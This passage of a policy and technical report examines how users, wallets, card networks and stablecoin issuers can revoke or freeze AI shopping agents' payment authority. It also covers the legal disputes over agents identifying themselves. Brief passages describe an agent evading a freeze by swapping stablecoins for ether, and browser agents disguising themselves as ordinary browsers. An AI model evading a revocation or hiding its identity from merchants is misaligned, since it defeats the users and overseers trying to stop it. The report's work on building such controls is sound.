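8. The card issuer approves or declines the payment. AP2 doesn't require it to check the mandate, but it can decline if the user has called.

A withdrawal could take effect at any step from the third to the eighth, but AP2 doesn't require anyone at these steps to check whether the user has changed her mind.

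The wallet is the best place to record the withdrawal of a mandate. The user already has an account there, and the agent needs a card token from the wallet for each purchase, so one entry stops new purchases at every merchant. This fails if the platform runs the wallet, which AP2 allows, because the user then depends on the company whose agent she wants to stop. If the mandate covers payment methods in two wallets, she has to record the withdrawal in both.

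A merchant can also check with the user by returning an error that means it can't confirm the mandate's limits. The agent can then bring the user back to approve the purchase herself. This provides a live check without new infrastructure, but a user who is asleep will miss the purchase.

### What AP2 leaves to implementers

| Matter | What AP2 provides | What implementers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
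| Expiry | An optional end date, preferably the earliest that lets the agent finish | A maximum lifetime, and whether to accept a mandate with no end date |
| Reuse | The agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection; a separate limit can allow repeat purchases | Whether wallets and networks also refuse overlapping purchases, which AP2 permits but doesn't require |
| Budgets | A range for each payment and a total for repeated use | Who keeps the running total, and how two wallets share it |
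| Revocation | No message and no status check | How the user withdraws, whom she tells and how verifiers find out |
| Management | A recommendation that the shopping agent let users manage active mandates | How to withdraw when the agent or platform doesn't cooperate |

AP2's sample mandates expire after one hour, which would be too short for an agent that may need to wait weeks for a price to drop.

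AP2 has no daily spending cap either. An implementer can approximate one by allowing one payment a day of at most $200, but the agent then can't make two $100 purchases on the same day. AP2 defines the payment range in cents, so $200 is 20,000, but the amounts in its short range example and its budget example appear to be in dollars. A verifier that read 20,000 as dollars would allow a payment 100 times too large.

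An implementer can add a status check to an AP2 mandate, because the mandate's credential format has an optional field for pointing to a status list. But a verifier that doesn't support the check may ignore the field and accept a withdrawn mandate.

The safer way is to write the check as a new kind of limit, which AP2 allows. Verifiers must treat any limit they don't recognise as failed, so a verifier that hasn't upgraded would refuse the purchase or send it back to the user. The drawback is that honest agents can't buy unattended from merchants that haven't upgraded. The designer must also make sure the agent can't leave the limit out, because AP2 lets agents withhold parts of a mandate that a verifier doesn't need.

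### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification for proving what a user authorised. Mastercard has published it openly, with sample software, and designed it to work on other payment networks too. For purchases in the user's absence, it uses three layers of signed credentials:

| Layer | Who signs | What it does | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
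| 1 | The credential provider, such as a wallet | Links the user and her card to a key on her device | 1 year |
| 2 | The user, with that key | Sets the limits and names the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | Authorises one purchase, with one part for the network and another for the merchant | 5 minutes |

Layer 2 serves as an open mandate and layer 3 as a closed one. The five-minute lifetime is a clear improvement on AP2, where a closed mandate doesn't have to expire. It gives a merchant that already holds a closed mandate at most five minutes to use it after a withdrawal.

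Layer 3's short lifetime doesn't restrain an agent that keeps shopping, because the agent can keep signing new ones until layer 2 expires. Mastercard's overview lists the format, limits and verification procedures as within the specification's scope, and key management and dispute resolution as outside it. Revocation is in neither list. A platform should therefore agree with the network on how to report a withdrawal before it lets users sign 30-day mandates.

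The payment network is a promising place to report a withdrawn mandate, because it could keep one record covering every wallet and merchant it serves. Verifiable Intent gives the network its own part of layer 3, whereas AP2 involves it only where applicable. Revoking the layer 1 credential instead would be excessive, because every agent the user has authorised through it would lose its authority.

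### Standardisation at the FIDO Alliance

Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the donation of the protocol (AP2) on the day version 0.2 came out. Verifiable Intent, a specification Google developed with Mastercard, is also going to FIDO. According to AP2's documentation as of August 2026, two FIDO technical groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, are responsible for further work on the protocol. Neither specification has reached version 1.0.

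Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary. The first defines how the parties communicate consent and delegation, and the second turns that consent into evidence that banks, networks and merchants can check for themselves. His goals for the work include better evidence for disputes and stronger security, but he doesn't mention withdrawing consent.

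Adding a withdrawal step now would be much easier than adding it later. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so there are probably few verifiers to upgrade. Once thousands of merchants have built their checks without that step, any merchant that is slow to upgrade will lengthen the exposure window.

### A 30-day mandate withdrawn on day 10

Suppose a user lets an agent buy household supplies for 30 days, with a cap of $200 a day. On day 10 she withdraws the mandate, but the agent has already signed that day's closed mandate for $200, and the merchant has it.

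If she tells only the platform and the platform fails to act, the agent can keep buying for the remaining 20 days. That puts $4,000 at risk, plus the $200 already with the merchant. If she had to sign a new mandate each day, the agent's authority would end on day 10 and only the $200 would be at risk.

| Design | Still at risk after the withdrawal | Approvals in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day mandate, no verifier learns of the withdrawal | $4,200 | 1 |
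| Weekly renewal, no verifier learns of it | $1,000 | 5 |
| Daily renewal, no verifier learns of it | $200 | 30 |
| 30-day mandate, the wallet refuses from day 10 | $200 | 1 |

If all 100,000 users on the hypothetical platform were in the same position, 30-day mandates would put $420 million at risk, compared with $20 million under daily renewal.

With daily renewal, the platform would need 100,000 approvals a day, and a user who forgot to approve would get no supplies. Many people would also stop reading a screen they had to approve every morning, which would make their consent less meaningful. A wallet that records withdrawn mandates gives the same protection with a single approval. The mandate's end date is then a backup in case the wallet fails to act, and weekly renewal is a reasonable compromise for that purpose.

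None of these designs recovers the $200 already with the merchant. If the card issuer hasn't approved the payment yet, suspending the card token may stop it. Under AP2, a wallet may invalidate a card token it has already released if the agent signs overlapping mandates, and it could do the same after a mandate is withdrawn. Once the issuer has approved the payment, the user will probably have to cancel the order or ask for a refund.

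The amount can stay at risk for much longer if the closed mandate sets a later payment date, which AP2 permits. An order that the agent signs on day 10 could result in a card charge on day 25, so the wallet should check for such orders when it records a withdrawal.

### Who bears the loss

Even if a withdrawal works technically, the user may still have to pay. In agency law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority in English law, is the authority a third party can reasonably believe the agent has because of the principal's words or actions.

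Under section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

The English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879) reached a similar result. A husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his behalf. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay for what she bought afterwards because the trader didn't know about the insanity.

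*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, arguing that a user who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and without notice of the withdrawal. In the 30-day example, a merchant that sold to the agent on day 11 would have seen the user's signed limits and an end date 19 days away. If nobody had told the merchant of the withdrawal, the user would probably bear the loss, unless card rules or consumer law shifted it.

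A status check can move that loss to the merchant. Blycha and colleagues argue that a merchant will find it hard to show that it reasonably relied on the agent if a contract required it to verify the agent's authority and it sold despite a failed check. The contract can also treat a revocation as notice to the merchant from the time it is recorded. For merchants outside the contract, whether a public record counts as notice depends on legislation.

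A clause that holds merchants responsible as soon as a withdrawal is recorded can be unfair to a careful merchant. If merchants download a status list every 15 minutes, one that makes a sale five minutes after the withdrawal may have followed every rule and still bear the loss. It would be fairer to start the merchant's responsibility when its next download is due and have the platform cover losses from sales made between the withdrawal and that time. The parties would need reliable records of when the user withdrew the mandate and when each verifier received notice.

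Contracts can also delay a withdrawal. In the registry system that Blycha and colleagues propose, a revocation takes effect only after any agreed notice period or time to fix a breach has run out. That suits an ordinary commercial dispute, but a contract for shopping agents should waive these periods in an emergency.

Lawyers still disagree about whether these rules apply to software, because a program is not a legal person. Blycha and colleagues cite two closely related cases, but neither settles the question. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not its software.

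A merchant might not need to rely on agency law, since it could argue that the mandate is the user's own signed promise to pay for purchases within the limits she set. Daily renewal would also weaken that argument, because a mandate that expired on day 10 would not cover a purchase made on day 11.

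## Deciding whether agents must pay with designated credentials

An agent whose card tokens are blocked can still pay with the user's ordinary card number, a card she has saved with a shop, or a transfer made by logging in to her bank. It can also pay in stablecoins, digital money that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The bank or shop often can't distinguish these payments from the user's own. Blocking the whole card or login can stop them, but it also stops the user from paying that way.

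The alternative is to require agents to pay with designated credentials, which issuers give only to agents and which verifiers can recognise. A single order could then stop payments by every compliant agent without affecting people's own payments. But whoever decides which agents get these credentials can shut an agent out of the market by refusing it one.

### Four policies

With no rule, agents can pay by any method. A voluntary scheme rewards the use of designated credentials, for example with better dispute rights, so that a user gets her money back if her agent exceeds the limits she signed. A card network or merchant can go further and make designated credentials a condition of doing business, and a law could require them everywhere.

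| | No rule | Voluntary scheme | Network or merchant rule | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents that happen to use designated credentials | Grows with the value of the benefits | Most honest agents on that network or at that shop | Potentially every way of paying in the country |
| Cost | Nothing now, but broader blocks in an emergency | Someone has to fund the refunds | Merchants and platforms pay for upgrades and approval | The same, plus public supervision |
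| Enforceability | Nothing to enforce | An agent without the credential loses the benefit | By contract, if someone can detect the agent | By fines, if an authority can find the operator |
| Competition | Open to any agent | Approved agents have an advantage | Networks and large shops can exclude rivals | Fixed costs favour large platforms |
| Users with no eligible card | Can use an agent with any payment method | Can use an agent, without the benefits | Can't use an agent there | Can't use an agent at all, unless the law provides another designated option |
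| Harmful agent | Uses whatever works | Stays outside | Poses as a person or pays elsewhere | Poses as a person or operates from abroad |

Enforcement is hardest for agents that work inside the user's own browser. The AI Agent Index, a database of deployed agents, found no published way for websites to identify Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can shop for users. Comet's requests appear to come from a home internet address, and outside testers report that it sends the same identifying text as Google's Chrome. A card network that bans agents from using ordinary card numbers would therefore have trouble detecting when Comet enters one.

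The voluntary scheme avoids this problem because the agent has a reason to identify itself, but the reward for doing so has to be real. When Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, it had not published detailed guidance on disputes over agents' purchases, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site.

US law gives users of bank logins little certainty either. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer generally counts as authorised if it was made by a person the consumer gave access to her account, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule refers to a person and doesn't mention AI agents. A scheme that promised a refund whenever an agent broke its signed limits would clearly be better for users.

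### How much a rule would cover

Let d be the share of agent spending that already uses designated credentials, and m the share of the rest that would move to them under a rule. The share still out of reach is

U = (1 − d) × (1 − m).

If d is 70% and m is 50%, both figures invented for illustration, then U = 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If agents across the market spend $20 million a day, a fault that affects them all equally would leave $250,000 an hour out of the switch's reach without the rule and $125,000 with it. If only a tenth of the remaining spending moved, U would be 27%, and the rule would hardly be worth its cost.

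This arithmetic doesn't hold for deliberate fraud. Suppose fraudsters account for $45,000 of the $6 million a day that starts outside the scheme, and none of them moves into it. The rule brings in $3 million of honest spending and raises coverage from 70% to 85%, but the switch still reaches none of the fraud.

The rule does raise the fraud's share of spending outside the scheme, from 0.75% to 1.5%. If the costs are the same as for a failed status check, refusing a payment costs merchants less than accepting it once that share exceeds about 1%. They would therefore gain by refusing every agent without a designated credential, provided they could tell that the buyer was an agent.

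Requiring agents to pay with designated credentials is mainly useful against accidents. A faulty model update or a hijacked platform affects agents whose operators followed the rules, so the emergency switch would work on their credentials. Stopping criminals requires other controls, such as ordinary fraud detection.

### Card networks as gatekeepers

Visa runs the switch in its scheme and also decides which agents may take part. When VentureBeat asked for the approval criteria, Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, said approved agents met Visa's standards for trust and reliability, but did not give the criteria or say whether Visa charged for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long approval took.

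VentureBeat warns that Visa could favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to block competitors' agents or politically controversial organisations. Merchants already resent Visa's fees. At the time of the launch, the US Department of Justice was investigating Visa's rules for routing debit payments, and European regulators were examining Visa's and Mastercard's fees. Those investigations concern ordinary cards, but if every agent had to go through a network's approval process, the networks would also control which agents could pay the same merchants.

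Birwadker argues that without a common scheme, merchants could face a patchwork of closed systems. Visa says it is working with the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and EMVCo to make its scheme compatible with others. Compatibility would let merchants recognise agents from several schemes, but it wouldn't help an agent that every scheme had rejected.

A network should separate its approval process from its emergency blocks, because approval can be slow and open to appeal while an emergency block has to be fast. It could publish its admission criteria, let an outside body hear appeals, and keep for itself only the power to suspend an approved agent for a short, fixed time. Otherwise the network could use a supposed emergency to remove a rival permanently.

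### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known US dispute over whether an agent must identify itself is about browsing and shopping, not payment credentials. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated October 31, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising its Comet browser as Chrome and to identify its AI agents openly. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

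In March 2026, a federal judge in California barred the assistant from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, soon put that order on hold and on August 4 overturned it. The main question was whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The answer depended on how the assistant worked:

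1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back navigation instructions.
4. Her browser follows the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court concluded that the user had accessed the store and the assistant was her tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court read that word to mean a person. It also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise people for using an AI browser.

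The court did not rule that agents may hide what they are. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so the decision leaves room for a merchant rule based on contract. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

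From September 20, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined a request to take Amazon out of Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Either way, Amazon evidently found a way to recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Meta's cooperation.

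On September 21, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that in the latest ruling a judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. US courts have yet to decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself, because the ruling didn't settle those claims.

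The August decision may not protect the invented platform, because its agents shop while the user is asleep, probably from the platform's own servers and without her browser. Ropes & Gray caution that the result could be different for an agent that contacts a website's servers directly.

### Freedom to delegate and the duty to identify

If a user may buy shoes herself, it seems odd for a shop to decide whether she can send software to do it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, made this case with Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity. They argue that a website with a legal veto over browsing tools could forbid password managers, price comparison tools and the screen readers that blind people use. They cite an estimate that suppressing airfare comparison services cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, covers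 only products sold on Amazon, so Amazon has a commercial reason to keep out agents that also search other shops.

Some research also depends on tools that don't identify themselves. The brief describes how ProPublica, a news organisation, wrote software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the software had been required to identify itself, Amazon could have shown it different results.

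Amazon's case is partly about safety. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon notes that these agents can act inside private, password-protected accounts, and argues that it can't protect customers from agents it doesn't recognise. It also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app has its own business dealings with the restaurant, while a shopping agent uses an account the customer already has, which weakens the comparison.

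Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, sees merit on both sides. He thinks website operators need the power to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses the conflict with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a website, who each decide how much to invest before bargaining over the gains. If the website can block agents at will, users and providers invest too little, because the website could later threaten to cut them off and demand a share of what they had built. If users can always delegate, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

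As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents. A website could refuse an uncertified agent, but could not turn away a certified one merely because it was automated. To qualify, an agent would need the user's authorisation, an audit trail and a way for the user to revoke its access. Zhang and Xu's simulations favour this arrangement, but the numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real market. The gatekeeper problem also remains unless the certifier is independent of both the networks and the large shops.

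Much of the conflict disappears if agents have to identify themselves only when they pay. An emergency switch for payments can work without identifying agents that only compare prices. The best starting point is a voluntary scheme with guaranteed refunds, after which a network could require designated credentials for unattended purchases by registered platforms. In return, merchants that accept the network's cards should not refuse a certified agent just because it is an agent. A legal requirement to use designated credentials can be postponed until people without an eligible card have a designated way to pay. This design gives up some safety, because an agent that never pays can still misuse a private account, and the shop has to deal with that through its own access controls.

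### Stablecoins and x402

No card network can switch off an agent that pays in stablecoins. Stablecoins exist on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and whoever holds the private key to an address on the ledger can spend what is there. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402, an open protocol that builds such payments into ordinary web requests. Its name comes from 402, a long-neglected web status code meaning "payment required". A typical payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle, works like this:

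1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a market report.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation containing the amount, the recipient, a time limit and a one-time number.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The server, or a service called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the payment to the ledger.
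6. The server delivers the report.

The agent needs no card, bank account or network approval, which helps users who have no eligible card. This also lets anyone set up a paying agent in minutes. A facilitator can refuse a suspicious payment, but a merchant can use another facilitator or submit payments itself.

The stablecoin's issuer has a stronger control. USDC is a program on the ledger that records how much each address holds. The program also contains a blocklist, which only an account authorized by Circle can change. Circle freezes an address by adding it to the list. The program then rejects any transfer to or from that address, including the kind x402 uses, until Circle takes the address off the list. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also freeze addresses and can destroy the coins in them.

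Once Circle sends the order, the freeze usually takes effect within seconds or minutes, and merchants don't have to check a separate status list. Getting Circle to act is harder, because the agent's platform can only request a freeze and nothing in an address shows that it belongs to an agent. If each of the 100,000 agents had its own address, Circle would need a list of them all and would have to block each one. It would also have to do this on every blockchain where the agents held USDC, because each blockchain has its own copy of the program. If the agents shared one address, a single freeze would stop them all, but it would also lock up every user's money.

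An agent that expects a freeze can exchange its stablecoins for ether, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain. No company can freeze ether, because it has no issuer and no program with a blocklist. An address can spend it if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough. To freeze ether, the operators of Ethereum's computers would have to agree to ignore certain payments or change the ledger's rules. Most of them changed the rules in 2016 to recover money from a large theft, but that took weeks and split the network in two. Other tokens on Ethereum have a freeze function only if their creators included one.

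The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to be able to freeze them under a lawful order. Issuers will therefore have the ability to freeze the coins, but a platform whose agents start misbehaving overnight is unlikely to have a court order.

The user can avoid depending on the issuer by giving the agent a designated wallet. Some wallets are programs on the ledger. With one of these, the user keeps the master key, and the program lets the agent's key spend up to $200 a day. She can remove the agent's key with one transaction, which stops new payments in every currency the wallet holds, including ether. The platform could hold a key that can only suspend agents, so it could act while she slept. It would still have to suspend 100,000 wallets one by one, unless they were all built to check a single shared switch before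 paying.

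## Closing the gaps where a revoked card credential can still pay

A card payment can still succeed after someone has suspended the card token or blocked the card behind it. The card's chip may approve a purchase without contacting the bank, or a merchant may complete a sale before requesting the bank's approval. If the bank doesn't respond, the card network may approve the payment on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing. A merchant may also charge a card it has stored, or collect a payment that the bank approved before the block. For shopping agents the main risks are stand-in processing, stored cards and earlier approvals, because the other routes mostly need a physical card.

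### Approval without asking the bank

A chip card can approve a small purchase offline. The terminal sends the amount to the chip, which checks it against limits the bank has stored there. The merchant sends the approval to the bank later. The chip can't check offline whether the bank has blocked the card. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require the bank to accept a payment that the chip has approved this way.

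A floor limit is an amount below which a merchant can accept a card without asking the bank for approval. Mastercard mostly rules out such limits by requiring online approval for every purchase except offline chip payments of up to $200 (€200 in Europe) or the local contactless limit, sales at one class of unattended terminal, and some transit fares. None of these exceptions covers a purchase on a website. Visa is retiring its Card Recovery Bulletin, a list of blocked cards left over from floor limits that merchants could check before a small sale, on October 23, 2026, according to *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026) from Marqeta, which processes payments for card issuers.

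Some sellers can't wait for the bank's approval, so they request it later. A transit gate opens when the passenger taps her card, and the operator contacts the bank afterwards. Mastercard lets the operator claim a first fare without approval, up to a limit set for each country. On an aircraft with no connection, the crew's terminal stores the payments and sends them after landing.

A shopping agent pays online, so it doesn't insert a chip card or pass through a transit gate. The nearest equivalent is a shop that takes an order and requests approval later, when it ships the goods. If the platform has suspended the card token by then, the request fails and the shop keeps the goods. A shop that delivers before requesting approval, such as one selling film downloads, would probably bear the loss.

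### When the network stands in for the bank

The token service provider checks a card token before the card issuer sees the payment request, so a suspended token fails at that point. A block in the issuer's own system takes effect only when the issuer answers. If the issuer doesn't answer in time, the network or another processor decides for it.

Suppose the shoe buyer's bank blocks her card in its own system at 2:00 a.m. and loses its connection at 2:10. Her agent tries to pay at 2:15. The card token is still active in the vault and the bank doesn't respond, so the network, which has no record of the block, approves the payment. If the platform had suspended the token in the vault, the payment would have failed at the second step, before the outage mattered. This follows from the order of the steps, but a bank should confirm it in a test.

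Banks can't avoid the problem by opting out of stand-in processing. Mastercard generally requires them to use it for all their Mastercard cards, with limits at or above Mastercard's defaults, and holds them liable for every payment the service approves. In the European Economic Area and the UK, a bank may choose another processor, but that processor must also provide a back-up service, and the limits still can't go below Mastercard's defaults.

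The limits reduce the loss from a fast fault. For standard US debit cards, Mastercard lets a bank lower the total for the first day of stand-in to $50. If 10,000 of the invented platform's agents had such cards from banks that were out of contact, they could spend at most $500,000 that day, compared with $2 million under their own $200 caps. For business debit cards, the lowest permitted total is $750, which would not reduce the loss because it is above the agents' $200 cap.

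### Exception files

A card issuer can tell the network in advance which cards to refuse. The Czech Banking Association's *Exception file* describes Visa's version as a file of card numbers for which the issuer has already decided the response. According to Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications*, Marqeta gives newly enrolled card programmes a setting in which Visa checks the file only during stand-in processing. In the "all-respond" setting, Visa checks it for every payment and refuses the listed cards even when the issuer is available.

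The file lists card numbers, so an entry affects everything the user does with that card. Marqeta doesn't explain how Visa treats a card token linked to a listed card. The entry should stop the token if Visa checks the file after it has supplied the real card number. Marqeta doesn't say that suspending a token adds the card to the file, so it probably doesn't. A bank that wants to suspend the token and list the card has to send a separate order for each.

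### Merchants that charge a stored card

Suppose an agent signs the user up for a monthly coffee delivery. The shop starts each charge itself, so shutting down the agent or revoking its access token won't stop the charges.

The shop still has to ask for approval, and whether it gets it depends on which credential it stored. If it stored the agent's card token, suspending that token in the vault should stop the charges. If it stored the user's real card number or a card token of its own, the charges will continue until the user cancels the subscription or the bank blocks the card. Replacing the card may not stop them either, because services such as Visa's Account Updater can pass the new details to the shop.

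Deleting a card token from a wallet is less certain to stop payments than suspending it, because Mastercard already lets banks keep a deleted token active for subscriptions. On October 16, 2026, Mastercard changes how it handles payments that cardholders or merchants start with such tokens. Marqeta says the purpose is to simplify processing, so it is unclear whether more of these payments will succeed. Banks should test deleted tokens again after that date.

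The reason a bank gives for refusing a charge also affects whether the merchant can retry it. If the bank reports a lost, stolen or expired card, or an invalid number, Mastercard forbids an online merchant from ever retrying the same purchase with the same card details. The ban doesn't cover vaguer refusals, so a shop could retry a subscription charge every night, and one attempt might arrive while the bank is offline and the network is deciding on its behalf.

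### Payments the bank has already approved

Mastercard generally gives merchants seven days to submit an approved payment for clearing, the step that leads to the transfer of money. If the bank approved only an estimate, as it might for a hotel stay, merchants have 30 days. One approval can also cover several part-payments, for example when a shop ships an order in two boxes. The merchant doesn't need the bank's approval again in any of these cases, so a hotel booked by an agent could charge the card four weeks after the platform suspended the card token. A hotel that wants to raise the approved amount must send a new request, which the suspension should block.

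If merchants on the example platform submit each payment one day after approval, about $20 million of purchases are waiting to clear at any moment. Many will be legitimate purchases made before the fault, and the merchants may have already shipped the goods.

Visa has a second file that can block clearing. Marqeta reports that Visa turned it on by default for all card issuers on April 17, 2026, and checks it whether or not the bank is available. To block clearing, the bank has to list the card under one of six codes, which cover lost, stolen and closed cards, invalid numbers and orders to seize the card. Listing a card as "do not honor" or expired does not block clearing.

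The clearing file suits a card the bank has cancelled outright. If the bank approves a payment after listing the card, Visa may change the entry to a weaker code, which ends the clearing protection. So a bank can't rely on the file to stop an agent while approving the user's own purchases on the same card. Marqeta mentions no exemption for payments approved before the listing, so merchants could go unpaid for legitimate orders. Visa charges $0.05 a month for each listed card, or $5,000 a month for 100,000 cards, which is small compared with the harm from blocking the wrong payments.

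Cancelling individual orders is more precise. Once a sale is cancelled, Mastercard requires the merchant to send a reversal within 24 hours, and the bank must free the user's money within 60 minutes of matching the reversal to the original request. If the merchant believes in good faith that an online payment is fraudulent, it has 72 hours from the original request to change the approval to a refusal. It must then tell the customer that the purchase can't go ahead and how to get in touch. This rule would cover orders from a thief who had stolen the platform's keys. An agent's mistake, such as buying the wrong size of shoe, isn't fraud, so the user would have to cancel that order in the ordinary way.

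### The first hour on the shopping platform

The number of payments that get through depends on where the block is and how many banks are answering. The following assumptions are invented, except for the platform's size and daily cap, which are the same as before:

- The 100,000 agents spend steadily in payments of $100, which makes 8,333 attempts an hour.
- Merchants also attempt 300 charges an hour for subscriptions that the agents started, using card details the shops had stored themselves.
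- The users make 8,333 payments an hour of their own with the same cards.
- Every block is in place when the hour begins.
- Stand-in processing approves any payment that no file tells it to refuse.

A bank may fail to answer some requests even on a normal day. In Europe, Mastercard treats a failure rate above 1% in two months out of six as substandard, so 1% is a reasonable rate to assume for an ordinary hour. The other case is an outage at banks that hold 10% of the cards.

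| Where the block is | Agent-related payments that pass, 1% unanswered | The same, 10% unanswered | Users' own payments refused, 10% unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 8,633 | 8,633 | 0 |
| Agents' card tokens suspended in the vault | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Cards blocked only in the banks' own systems | 86 | 863 | 7,500 |
| Cards blocked in the banks' systems and listed in the exception file | 0 | 0 | 8,333 |

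The vault suspension lets through only the 300 subscription charges, worth $30,000. The banks' own blocks apply to the whole card, so they stop subscriptions too, but they fail whenever a bank doesn't respond. The bank blocks let slightly fewer payments through than the vault suspension if less than about 3.5% of requests go unanswered (300 ÷ 8,633), but they also stop thousands of the users' own purchases an hour.

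The comparison makes the vault look better than it is, because suspending the card tokens one at a time, at 100 a second, would let about 1,160 more payments through. The table also leaves out clearing. Under the one-day assumption, merchants would collect payment for another 8,333 earlier purchases in the same hour, whether the block was in the vault or only in the banks' systems.

### What the remedies cost

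Suspending card tokens in the vault should come first, although it also stops agents that were working properly. If one agent in five was faulty, the suspension would refuse 6,667 legitimate purchases in the hour. At $1 of annoyance each, those refusals would cost $6,667, while the suspension would prevent about $167,000 of bad purchases.

The platform can require its agents to start subscriptions only with their own card tokens, so that the vault can stop those payments too. The 300 charges in the example would then fail along with everything else. Some of them might pay for insurance or a phone line, so the platform should warn affected users before the next charge is due.

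An exception file is worth using when the bank intends to block the whole card anyway, because it keeps the block working through an outage. When only the agent is at fault, the file adds little protection beyond a vault suspension and also blocks the user's own purchases.

Another remedy is to set stand-in limits to zero for agents' card tokens, so that the network never approves an agent's payment on a bank's behalf. Mastercard generally doesn't allow this, because limits can't go below its defaults. The exception is US debit cards, for which a bank may lower the limit on online purchases, with no stated minimum. However, that limit applies to a whole card programme, so lowering it would also affect people who shop without agents. Even if the networks created a separate limit for agents, setting it to zero would mean that an hour's outage at banks with 10% of the cards led to 833 honest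 purchases being refused on a day when nothing was wrong with the agents. A zero limit makes more sense as a temporary emergency order when the vault suspension is slow or incomplete.

Mastercard can already do something similar after detecting fraud. It may, at its sole discretion, refuse some or all stand-in requests for a range of card numbers. However, that range can include many people who have no agent, and a faulty agent may not count as fraud.

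Mastercard's On-Demand Decisioning service, which lets banks place their own approval and refusal rules on the network, may be a more selective option. If the rules can use the token requestor's ID, a bank could refuse payments from the platform's agents even while its own system was down, and still accept the user's other payments. Before including the service in an emergency plan, banks would need to check that it supports such a rule and applies it during stand-in processing.

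## Checking that a revocation has taken effect

After a platform gets confirmation of a revocation, it still has to check that verifiers refuse the credential, because the confirmation can be wrong. Google told users on the deletion screen for API keys, which programs use to call Google's services, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests," but deleted keys kept working for minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials that the security company Aikido ran in 2026. In each trial, Leon deleted a new key and kept sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came nearly 8 minutes after deletion in the shortest trial and nearly 23 minutes after in the longest, with a median of about 16 minutes.

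The deleted keys also worked for some requests and not others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because the deletion had reached only some of Google's servers. A user who tried the key once and was refused could easily have concluded that it no longer worked. If a deleted key still works for a random 5% of requests, it takes 59 refusals in a row to bring the chance of that mistake below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

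Google's service account keys, another type of credential, stopped working about five seconds after deletion, so the company's size doesn't explain the delay. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened Leon's report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

### Six stages from the order to the result

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. In their system, gateways check an agent's authority before passing its request to a tool such as a database, and receivers collect revocation messages and forward them to the gateways.

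| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
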